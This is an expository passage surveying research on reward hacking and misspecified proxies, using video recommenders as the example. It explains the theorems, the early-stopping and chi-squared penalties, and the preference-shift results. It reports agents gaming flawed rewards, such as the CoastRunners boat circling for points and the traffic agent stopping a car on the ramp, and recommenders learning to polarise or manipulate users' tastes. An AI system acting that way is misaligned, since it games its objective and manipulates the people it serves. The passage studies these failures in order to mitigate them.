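Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. At each review, the company rewards only the attributes that currently matter most and least, weighted correctly, and holds the rest fixed. In the example, the creator first balances completion against accuracy and reaches a value of 58, then balances completion against usefulness and reaches 62. Repeating this leads to the best possible value, 64. However, the company must know at every review how much each attribute matters. For accuracy and usefulness, it has to check facts and ask viewers.

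### Rewards that can never mislead

A company might hope to find a proxy that is imperfect but safe, so that earning more of it never makes things worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this precisely. Two reward functions are hackable if some policy π′ has a higher expected return than another policy π under one function but a lower expected return under the other. They are unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

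The paper's example is a robot that can clean three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms equally is safe, because no choice of rooms earns more proxy reward and less true reward than another. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but less true reward.

The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. The safe proxy is no longer safe if policies can choose actions at random. Suppose a recommender has three videos, worth 0, 1 and 3 to viewers, and its proxy gives 1 point for the best video and 0 for the others.

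| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always show the worst video | 0 | 0 |
| Always show the middle video | 0 | 1 |
| Always show the best video | 1 | 3 |
| Show the best video 10% of the time, the worst 90% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Among the first three policies, a higher proxy return never comes with a lower true return. But the fourth has a higher proxy return than always showing the middle video, and a lower true return. A proxy that ranked all three videos correctly could still rank policies wrongly. If it gave the worst, middle and best videos 0, 2 and 3 points, always showing the middle video would earn 2 and an even mix of the best and worst would earn 1.5, even though the mix has a true return of 1.5 and the middle video only 1.

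A random mix of policies earns the weighted average of their returns, so the proxy has to get the relative sizes of the gaps between those returns right as well as their order. This leads to the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region where designers can change every probability slightly in any direction and still have an allowed policy. On such a set, if a pair of reward functions is unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return, the two must rank all the policies identically, which makes a safe proxy equivalent to the true reward in different units.

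The set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, contains an open set. Ruling out policies that earn little proxy reward doesn't help, because the remaining policies still contain an open set. Allowing only policies that are almost deterministic doesn't help either, for the same reason.

If the list of policies is finite, however, every true reward has a safe proxy that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently in some respect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, not all lie on a straight line. With only two policies, for instance, any reward that distinguishes them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The paper also extends the impossibility result to systems that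 plan with an imperfect model of the world, but finds no matching positive result for finite lists.

A recommender that always shows its top-ranked video falls under the finite case, but one that experiments at random does not. The finite result shows only that some safe proxy exists, and completed views are not one, because joke A gets more of them than explainer B even though B satisfies viewers more. The reward is therefore hackable even when the only two policies are showing A and showing B.

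The definition is very strict. A single reversed pair makes a reward hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. The definition even counts excellent policies with a low proxy return that the system would never find, and Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to correct the proxy, and one of its guarantees compares only the optimised policy with a reference policy. This condition is much easier to satisfy, and it covers the choice a company faces when it decides whether to replace its current feed.

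### Stopping before the proxy goes wrong

Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why optimising a proxy can help and then hurt. They represent each policy as a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function is a direction through that shape. Optimisation moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a side, then along that side in a direction that still increases the proxy.

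For a single choice of video, the point consists of each video's share of the feed. Suppose a joke scores 3 on the proxy and 2 in true value, an explainer scores 2 and 3, and a dud scores 0 on both. Each video starts with an equal share of the feed.

| Stage | Joke | Explainer | Dud | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Duds gone | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
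| Only jokes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

At first, the system can earn more reward by dropping duds, which also benefits viewers. Once the duds are gone, it can earn more reward only by replacing explainers with jokes.

The designers can stop training before the true reward starts to fall if they know roughly how large the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward might be. Karwowski and colleagues compare the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved with the rate the system would achieve by moving straight in the proxy's direction. Training should stop when the first rate falls below sin θ times the second. They prove that, until then, the reward has not fallen under any reward function within the angle θ of the proxy.

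In the example, the angle is about 38°, so the system should stop once the rate falls below 62% of the full rate. The rate starts at 100% and drops to 33% when jokes begin to replace explainers, so training stops there. The true return at that point is 2.4, the highest on this path, although a feed of explainers alone would earn 3. Designers who wrongly believed the angle was at most 19° would continue training and end up with a feed of only jokes.

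In 30,400 runs on small artificial problems with randomly generated rewards, the true reward fell from its peak 19.3% of the time without early stopping. The cautious early-stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of problem. We can infer little about video feeds from the 19.3% figure, because their proxies and goals are not randomly generated.

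### Staying close to a known policy

In the last example, even a feed of only jokes is better for viewers than the feed they started with. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same kind of comparison to define reward hacking, comparing the optimised policy with a base policy, such as the feed the company already runs. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on what the base policy does. Hacking occurs if the policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

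They then prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ′ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, and σ and σ′ are their respective standard deviations. The last term, χ² (chi-squared), measures how far the new policy differs from the base policy. It is 0 if they behave identically and grows quickly if the new policy often does things the base policy rarely did.

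With the equal-shares feed as the base, the correlation is 0.79. For the feed without duds, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.45, and the actual gain is 0.73. For the feed of only jokes, it guarantees at least 0.31, and the actual gain is 0.33. A company that maximised the guaranteed gain instead of the proxy would therefore choose the feed without duds over the feed of only jokes.

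To use the formula, the company has to estimate r by measuring the true reward on a sample of what the base policy shows. The formula gives no guarantee for videos that the base policy never shows. It may not guarantee any improvement, in which case the safe choice is to keep the old feed. In the five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, unrestrained optimisation did worse than the base policy, and their best penalised versions did better.

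The penalty should apply to the situations a policy leads to, as well as to its individual choices. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step still led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A feed could drift in the same way if each video was slightly more shocking than the last.

The way a penalty measures distance also matters. Chatbot developers often use KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which Kwa and colleagues prove can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose an outcome has a proxy score of 1,000 and a one-in-a-billion chance under the base policy. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds 1 to the average score. The KL divergence is only about 0.013, while χ² is about 1,000. A policy can therefore earn a high proxy reward without getting any better or moving far on the KL measure. The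 theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, which score a chatbot's answers, also seemed to have light tails.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training the policy against a set of plausible proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward, rather than against a single proxy.

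### Goals that no reward on single steps can express

Even when designers know exactly what they want, some goals can't be expressed as a reward function of the usual form, which gives a number for each state and action and ignores how the system got there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*.

Suppose a service sends each user one video in the morning and one in the evening, either news or comedy, and wants each user to get one of each, in either order. The state records only the time of day. Call the rewards for news and comedy in the morning a and b, and in the evening c and d. The two acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c, while the two unacceptable ones earn a + c (news twice) and b + d (comedy twice). For the reward to work, both acceptable totals must be higher than both unacceptable ones. This is impossible because each pair of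 totals adds up to a + b + c + d.

Adding what the user saw in the morning to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then be 1 for an evening video of the other kind. Abel and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A state that records only the robot's position is not enough, but one that also records its previous direction is. Goals about variety, repetition or sequence in a video feed also depend on what came before, and recommenders usually keep a viewing history already. But there are many more possible histories than times of day, so the system has more to learn.

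Another option is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of policies that don't use chance. In the example, the service could count news and comedy separately and require at least one of each. The Kuaishou system has a similar structure, since it maximises watch time subject to limits on other behaviour.

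Richer states don't help with every case. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that no reward can distinguish between two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. This hardly matters, since nobody would see the difference. A more practical problem is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Adding the environment to the state would solve this, if the system can tell which environment it is in.

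For small problems, Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a precise list of acceptable policies, and a viewer who wants both to keep watching and to stop may not be able to supply one.

### When an imperfect reward still helps

The theorems show that a proxy can rarely match the goal perfectly, but this doesn't mean that every imperfect proxy does harm. Whether rewarding completed views does harm depends on the feed that optimisation starts from.

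When the four videos in the earlier example get equal shares of the feed, completed views and satisfaction have a correlation of −0.91, so completed views don't count as a proxy for satisfaction under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. A recommender that maximises completed views per impression shows only jokes, and average satisfaction falls from 3.5 to 3.0.

Now suppose that half the feed consists of duds, which 5% of viewers finish and which have an average satisfaction of 1.0. The four videos share the other half equally. The correlation between completion and satisfaction is now +0.59, because duds score low on both. The feed's average satisfaction starts at 2.3, and the same recommender, showing the same jokes, raises it to 3.0.

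Completed views rise in both cases, so the company can't tell from them which kind of feed it has.

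## Why viewing behaviour does not reveal what viewers value

People sometimes choose things they would rather not have chosen, and behaviour alone doesn't show when they are doing so. A company that can't tell from completed views whether its feed serves people might try to infer what viewers value from its records of every swipe, replay and return visit, and then reward the recommender for supplying it. This approach relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that what people choose shows what they want.

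### A viewer in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a viewer with an impulsive side and a reflective side. If a video appeals to the impulsive side, the viewer goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to continue. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows how a session will turn out on average.

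The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective side while it still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever the viewer would otherwise do with the time one video takes.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each video that the reflective side wants another.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that a video sets off the impulse to continue.

On average, the reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) videos. The impulsive side then keeps the viewer watching for another p/(1 − p), which are worth nothing and cost W each. This gives:

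average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the viewer stays away.

Suppose that v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the viewer wants five videos, and that the company steadily makes the feed more moreish.

| Moreishness | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
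| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Companies often compare two versions of a feed with an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users to the versions at random. In this example, tests would show longer sessions with each increase in moreishness up to 0.9, while the viewer's benefit fell from 10 to 1. At 0.95, the viewer would lose 9 by opening the app and so gives it up, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the viewer with a net benefit of zero.

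Longer sessions can also benefit the viewer. If the company raises the span to 0.9 and keeps moreishness at 0, the viewer watches an average of ten videos and gains 20. If it keeps the span at 0.8 and raises moreishness to 0.83, the average is also ten videos, but the viewer gains only 5.

Longer viewing can bring less benefit, even for a viewer with perfect self-control. Suppose a creator stretches a lesson on mending a tap from five short videos to ten, each worth half as much. The viewer needs all ten, so the session doubles, but the benefit falls from 10 to 5. The paper proves that if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the viewer than the best available feed, it is either more moreish than the best one or has both a longer span and less value per video.

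Moreish videos can be good, since the things that make people want another video often make them enjoy the first. If each video's value is 3 + p instead of 3, the benefit rises from 10 to a peak of 11.5 at a moreishness of 0.55, then falls to zero at 0.94. Sessions lengthen throughout, from 5 videos to nearly 20. A company that pursued engagement would therefore increase the benefit up to a moreishness of 0.55 and reduce it beyond that.

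The company in this model wants only to make viewers happy, but it harms them because it mistakes long sessions for good ones. A service with no advertising could therefore make the same mistake.

### One behaviour and many explanations

Behaviour alone cannot confirm the assumption that a viewer is in two minds, however much data there is, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide any explanation of what a person does into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

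Consider someone who always watches the frozen-lake clip to the end and always abandons the video about stale bread.

| What the viewer wants | How the viewer chooses |
|---|---|
| The lake clip | Correctly |
| The bread video | Correctly, except when a video withholds its outcome |
| Neither more than the other | By fixed habit |
| The bread video | By always picking the worse option |

All four explanations predict the same views, so the viewing record does not rule out even the last one. That explanation is absurd only because of what people already believe about each other.

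This problem is worse than ordinary uncertainty about tastes. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob has spotted his friends in the photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but it could probably distinguish them by showing both an article on federal politics, which Alice is more likely to click. More data helps in that case. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the explanations for that behaviour still can't be told apart.

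Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that this makes the problem worse. The simplest explanations include that the person wants nothing and just acts this way, and that the person wants to do exactly what they do. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe human error in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the realistic explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite. These results hold for what the paper calls reasonable programming languages, and the paper argues, but does not prove, that realistic explanations are long.

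To infer what viewers value from what they watch, a company also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People make these assumptions constantly and often agree on them. Nearly everyone would say, for example, that a man who watches clips until 3 a.m. before an exam has made a mistake. The theorem doesn't rule out inferring a lot from behaviour once a company has made a few such assumptions, but the company has to choose them and can't check them against the logs.

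Some behaviour is meant to influence the algorithm rather than to express a taste. Users who know roughly how a feed works may watch a niche video for longer than they care to, so that they get more like it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 people who use platforms with recommendations, and 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people see. The survey is too small to show how common this is.

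### Are choices still the fairest evidence?

A serious objection is that a company needs its own idea of what people ought to want before it can overrule what they watch, and a few engineers may judge this worse than millions of viewers do. Watching a video also takes time, which makes it stronger evidence than simply claiming to love documentaries. On this view, viewing choices are flawed evidence of what people value, but relying on them is less paternalistic than relying on any other evidence available.

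The reply is right about some feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no video is very moreish and all videos have about the same value, maximising session length is nearly the best thing a company can do for viewers. With the numbers used above, if moreishness never exceeds 0.1 and every video's value is within 0.1 of 3, the viewer loses at most about 1.3 out of a possible benefit of around 10. If moreishness can reach 0.5, the possible loss rises to about 4.1. Feeds that mix jokes, lessons and cliffhangers seem unlikely to meet either condition, but checking this for a particular app would require measurement.

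Inferring what people want from what they choose also relies on a normative assumption, that people make no systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this assumption as an approximation that often works, but point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

People's choices also contradict each other. A viewer may set a break reminder at nine in the evening and dismiss it at midnight. A company that counts only the views that follow has decided to respect the dismissal over the reminder. The company has also influenced the dismissal if its app starts the next video automatically, because the viewer then has fewer occasions to think about stopping.

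Inferring what viewers value from their choices therefore requires looking at more of those choices, including whether they open the app at all. Suppose W, the value of a viewer's alternatives, is spread evenly between 1 and 3 across viewers. With no moreishness, all of them open the app and watch five videos. At a moreishness of 0.8, only a third open it, but they watch nine videos each. The average session almost doubles, but viewing per potential viewer drops from five videos to three. A company that looked only at sessions would see this as an improvement. Visits are also imperfect evidence, since some people follow links from friends without deciding to use the service.

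The reply is a fair objection to designers who would substitute their own taste for the viewer's, but it does little to justify rewarding completed views, because finishing a video is among the least considered choices a person makes in a day. The objection also applies to Kleinberg and colleagues, who treat the reflective side's preferences as the real ones. Someone might believe on reflection that they should watch documentaries and still get more out of the jokes. Surveys, which some companies have added to their rewards, would mostly record the reflective side's answer.

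### Recommendations that change the viewer

People acquire tastes from what they watch, although the discussion so far has treated viewers' wants as fixed. A recommender that plans ahead can earn more reward by changing those tastes.

Suppose someone finishes 60% of cooking videos and 30% of shock clips, but after three shock clips they get used to the genre and finish 85%. A recommender that shows ten cooking videos gets 6 completed views on average. One that shows ten shock clips gets 0.9 from the first three and 5.95 from the other seven, or 6.85 in total. Shock clips produce more completed views than cooking videos in any session of seven or more videos, but a recommender that optimises only for the next video would never start showing them.

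*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why some tastes bring a recommender more reward than others. The platform may have more videos to satisfy them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. The recommender can manipulate users just by learning that certain sequences of videos bring in more reward, without any concept of manipulation.

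Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. In their causal diagram, a recommendation can affect the viewer's hidden opinions, and those opinions affect the next click. The system never observes the opinions, but it can learn which early recommendations lead to more clicks later. They tested this by using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each situation, to recommend political content to simulated users. The system consistently learned to polarise the users early on and then recommend content that matched the views it had induced.

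A recommender with a shorter horizon has no incentive to change users' preferences, but it can still change them. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) makes this point against proposals to keep recommenders short-sighted. A system that always shows people what they like best today may strengthen that taste without planning to. In the 2022 simulation, reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single spot, and a short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. By Carroll and colleagues' measure of unwanted change, the long-horizon policy was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was in turn 40% worse than a policy trained with a penalty for such changes.

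These effects are all simulated, and, as in the earlier simulation of session length, the researchers chose how their users would respond. Carroll and colleagues cite real-world studies in which changes to what people saw online affected their moods, beliefs and behaviour, so there is little doubt that content influences people. It is less clear whether a deployed recommender has learned to steer people's tastes to increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

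The number of platforms that use long-horizon training also matters. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for recommendation as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed, but Kuaishou's developers report systems in full operation. Both accounts can be true if a few companies have gone much further than the rest. The incentive to change viewers would then be strongest on those few platforms.

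### Which version of the viewer should count

A company that wants to avoid harmful changes to viewers' tastes has to specify which changes are harmful. A viewer might rate explainers 4 out of 5 and shock clips 2, then, after a month of watching shock clips, rate explainers 2.5 and shock clips 4.5. The month was a failure if judged by the viewer's original tastes, but a success if judged by the new ones.

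Recommendations can change a viewer's tastes. If the company then judges them by the new tastes, it rewards any manipulation that works, but if it uses the original tastes, it can't count learning to enjoy something new as a benefit. A viewer who has come to like opera can give the same ratings as one who has come to like shock clips, though most people would say that only the opera viewer had gained something. The ratings therefore don't show whether the change was good for the viewer.

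Carroll and colleagues call the viewer's initial preferences a "very crude" standard because people routinely change their minds. They suggest comparing the viewer's preferences with an estimate of how they would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. A policy then loses reward to the extent that the viewer values its choices more than this undisturbed viewer would have. In the cooking example, suppose the undisturbed viewer would still finish only 30% of shock clips. Each later clip then counts for 0.30 instead of 0.85, and the total for ten shock clips drops from 6.85 to 3.0, half the total for cooking. This method is overly cautious, since a recommender that got someone to love opera would also lose reward. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will penalise some safe policies.

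No better standard seems to be available. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process so that an event's value can depend on a person's preferences at the time. It compares eight natural definitions of serving that person. Each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

### Creators learn the reward too

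Creators respond to recommenders too. De Pasquale and colleagues treat users, the recommender and creators as a single feedback loop, in which creators move towards formats that get engagement, including emotionally charged and sensational ones.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) analyses this as a game. Each creator makes one item and decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Viewers benefit from quality and suffer from tricks, and they leave if an item is worse for them than their alternative. The platform shows each viewer the most engaging item that won't make them leave, and creators get paid only when the platform shows their work. The researchers then look for an equilibrium, in which no creator can gain by changing only their own strategy.

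A creator who wants to beat competitors will add clickbait until viewers are about to leave. Adding more then requires raising the video's quality to keep them. The best-made videos therefore also have the most clickbait, which may be why excellent videos so often have ridiculous thumbnails.

The simplest version has two creators, identical viewers and tricks that cost nothing. Let an item with no effort behind it be worth 1 to viewers, let each unit of quality add 1, and let each unit of tricks subtract 1. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator, and a unit of quality costs 1. The averages for the item that the platform shows are then:

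| Platform selects by | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Benefit to viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Chance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Selecting videos by engagement gives viewers as much quality as selecting by quality does, but the tricks cancel out the whole benefit. Viewers would be better off with random videos that nobody had put effort into. Immorlica and colleagues prove that whenever viewers are identical, selecting by engagement leaves them worse off than selecting at random, provided that an item made without effort has some value. If it has none, viewers get zero benefit from either method.

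Making tricks expensive can lower the quality of what viewers see. If a unit of tricks costs half as much as a unit of quality, average quality on screen falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators spend on tricks what they would have spent on quality. The paper concludes that publishing the ranking formula might help, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game it.

These conclusions depend on viewers being alike. With two kinds of viewer who differ in their tolerance for tricks, selecting by engagement does better than selecting at random in some cases and worse in others. With many very different kinds, selecting by quality can even produce more engagement than selecting by engagement, because creators who each court a small audience have little reason to invest. The model also favours the platform by assuming that viewers can tell before they watch whether an item is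 worth their time, whereas real clickbait works because they can't.

The evidence from real posts is thin. Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated posts from their own feeds. They measured tricks by how angry each post's author seemed, and quality by the number of likes. The two measures had a weak positive correlation, 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that angry posts get more likes.

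### Whose goal the reward should serve

Even a company that knew exactly what every viewer valued would still have to decide whose interests count. The four goals in TikTok's internal document covered users, creators and the platform, whose interests may conflict. A viewer who has to get up early may want the app to stop holding their attention at eleven, but the company and the creator of the next video earn money if the viewer keeps watching. Creators also compete with one another, and De Pasquale and colleagues describe how recommenders favour those who are already popular, which makes it harder for newcomers to get attention.

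The interests of users and the company can also coincide when they seem opposed. Fedorova and colleagues study protest campaigns in which users deliberately boost content they believe the algorithm suppresses. In their model, such a campaign can improve recommendations for people with minority tastes, and it also increases the engagement the company wants.

TikTok's list does not include the public. Suppose someone enjoys a video that falsely claims the town's water is poisoned. They watch it to the end, never regret it and would give it the top rating. The creator gets an audience and the company sells advertisements, but neighbours who have never used the app have to deal with the panic. Neither records of the viewer's behaviour nor surveys of the viewer would show the effect on those neighbours. To combine all these interests into one reward, a company has to decide how to weigh one person's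 enjoyment against another person's trouble, and viewing data does not provide those weights.

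## Experiments with agents trained on flawed rewards

Because there is no record of what viewers value, researchers can build a simulated world where they choose the goal. They train an agent (a system that acts in that world) on a proxy reward, then measure how well it achieves the goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example, an agent that the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent was rewarded with the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a good score would reflect finishing the race. But the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and still scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes behaviour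 like this to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

The boat example from one game cannot show how often agents exploit flawed rewards or what makes this more likely. Later experiments studied both questions by varying the reward and the agent.

### Larger models and lower true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They distinguished three kinds of flaw. A reward with a weighting flaw gives the right things the wrong relative importance. A reward with an ontological flaw uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea. A reward with a scope flaw covers too small an area or too short a time. Rewarding completed views is an ontological flaw, because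 it uses whether viewers finish a video to stand for whether they are glad they watched it.

They trained agents on each proxy and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall as models grew? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weighting | No | No |
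| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for health costs | Weighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weighting | No | No |
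| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Wrong measure | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces total cost | Wrong measure | Yes | No |

Rewards that measured the wrong thing led to harm in three of four cases, compared with one of four for rewards that measured the right things but weighted them badly. This is only weak evidence that choosing the wrong measure is worse, because the experiments used just nine hand-picked rewards.

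In the traffic simulation, behaviour changed abruptly as models got larger. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose that 20 cars slow from 25 to 20 metres per second to let one car in, so the average speed of all 21 is 20. If the merging car stops instead, the others stay at 25 and the average is 23.8, but the stopped car's driver never completes the trip. This switch was hard to predict from the smaller models' results.

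Two of the five harmful cases are more debatable, because whether the reward was wrong depends on whose goal it should serve. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger model imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible infections may cause unrest. In the diabetes simulation, the larger model lowered the patient's health risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. A patient with good insurance might well prefer this treatment.

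Larger models sometimes did better on both rewards. When the reward penalised shooting, larger Riverraid models survived longer and scored more points, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level.

Longer training, like a larger model, can make an agent more capable. The Riverraid reward with too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as models grew, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward first rose and then fell.

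Choosing a proxy that correlates well with a company's goal may not prevent these failures. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, yet agents still gained proxy reward at the goal's expense. The correlation was lower in fully trained agents than in agents from early in training. So even if completed views correlate with high ratings in today's feed, they may not after a recommender has spent months maximising completed views.

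Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies without measuring the true reward, by checking how far each policy's actions differed from those of a trusted one. They measured how often each of three detectors gave a harmful policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. The best detector for each task did so between 71% and 89% of the time, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, so a company would have to know in advance which one to trust.

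### How experts write rewards

Pan and colleagues introduced the flaws deliberately. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied whether people trained in reinforcement learning make such mistakes unintentionally. They gave 30 participants, mostly graduate students, an hour to write a reward for a simple game.

The agent in the game moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

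More than half of the participants (53%) wrote a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but many failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

One participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps by staying there. If it sets off for the food, it may get thirsty on the way and receive −1 per step until it gets back to the water.

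Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. A designer who gives one point for each completed view can similarly overlook how many points an agent can earn by filling a session with ten-second jokes.

The study also found that a reward can suit one learning method and fail with another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the same game, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, so how well a reward worked in the first test was almost no help in predicting how well it would work in the second. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had written their latest reward by trial and error, training an agent, looking at the result and adjusting the numbers.

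The participants' own rewards showed a similar pattern. Of the 22 participants whose rewards the researchers could assess in this way, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, a participant's discarded reward kept the agent from hunger for about 138,000 of a million training steps, while the final reward did so for about 1,000. The test is rather harsh, because participants passed only if no discarded reward did much better than their final one under any of the three algorithms.

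All but one participant added rewards or penalties to guide the agent, although a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms. The study covers one toy problem, but if the result holds more widely, a company that replaces its recommender's learning algorithm should recheck the reward too, even if the old system worked well.

### Training against a learned reward

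The rewards described so far were formulas that people wrote, but chatbot developers often use a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A feed that ranks videos by predicted completions also relies on a model's predictions.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimises a reward model's score too hard. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model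 against a proxy and recorded the score from the gold model as optimisation increased.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the original by KL divergence, the measure described earlier for keeping a policy close to a known one. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

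KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

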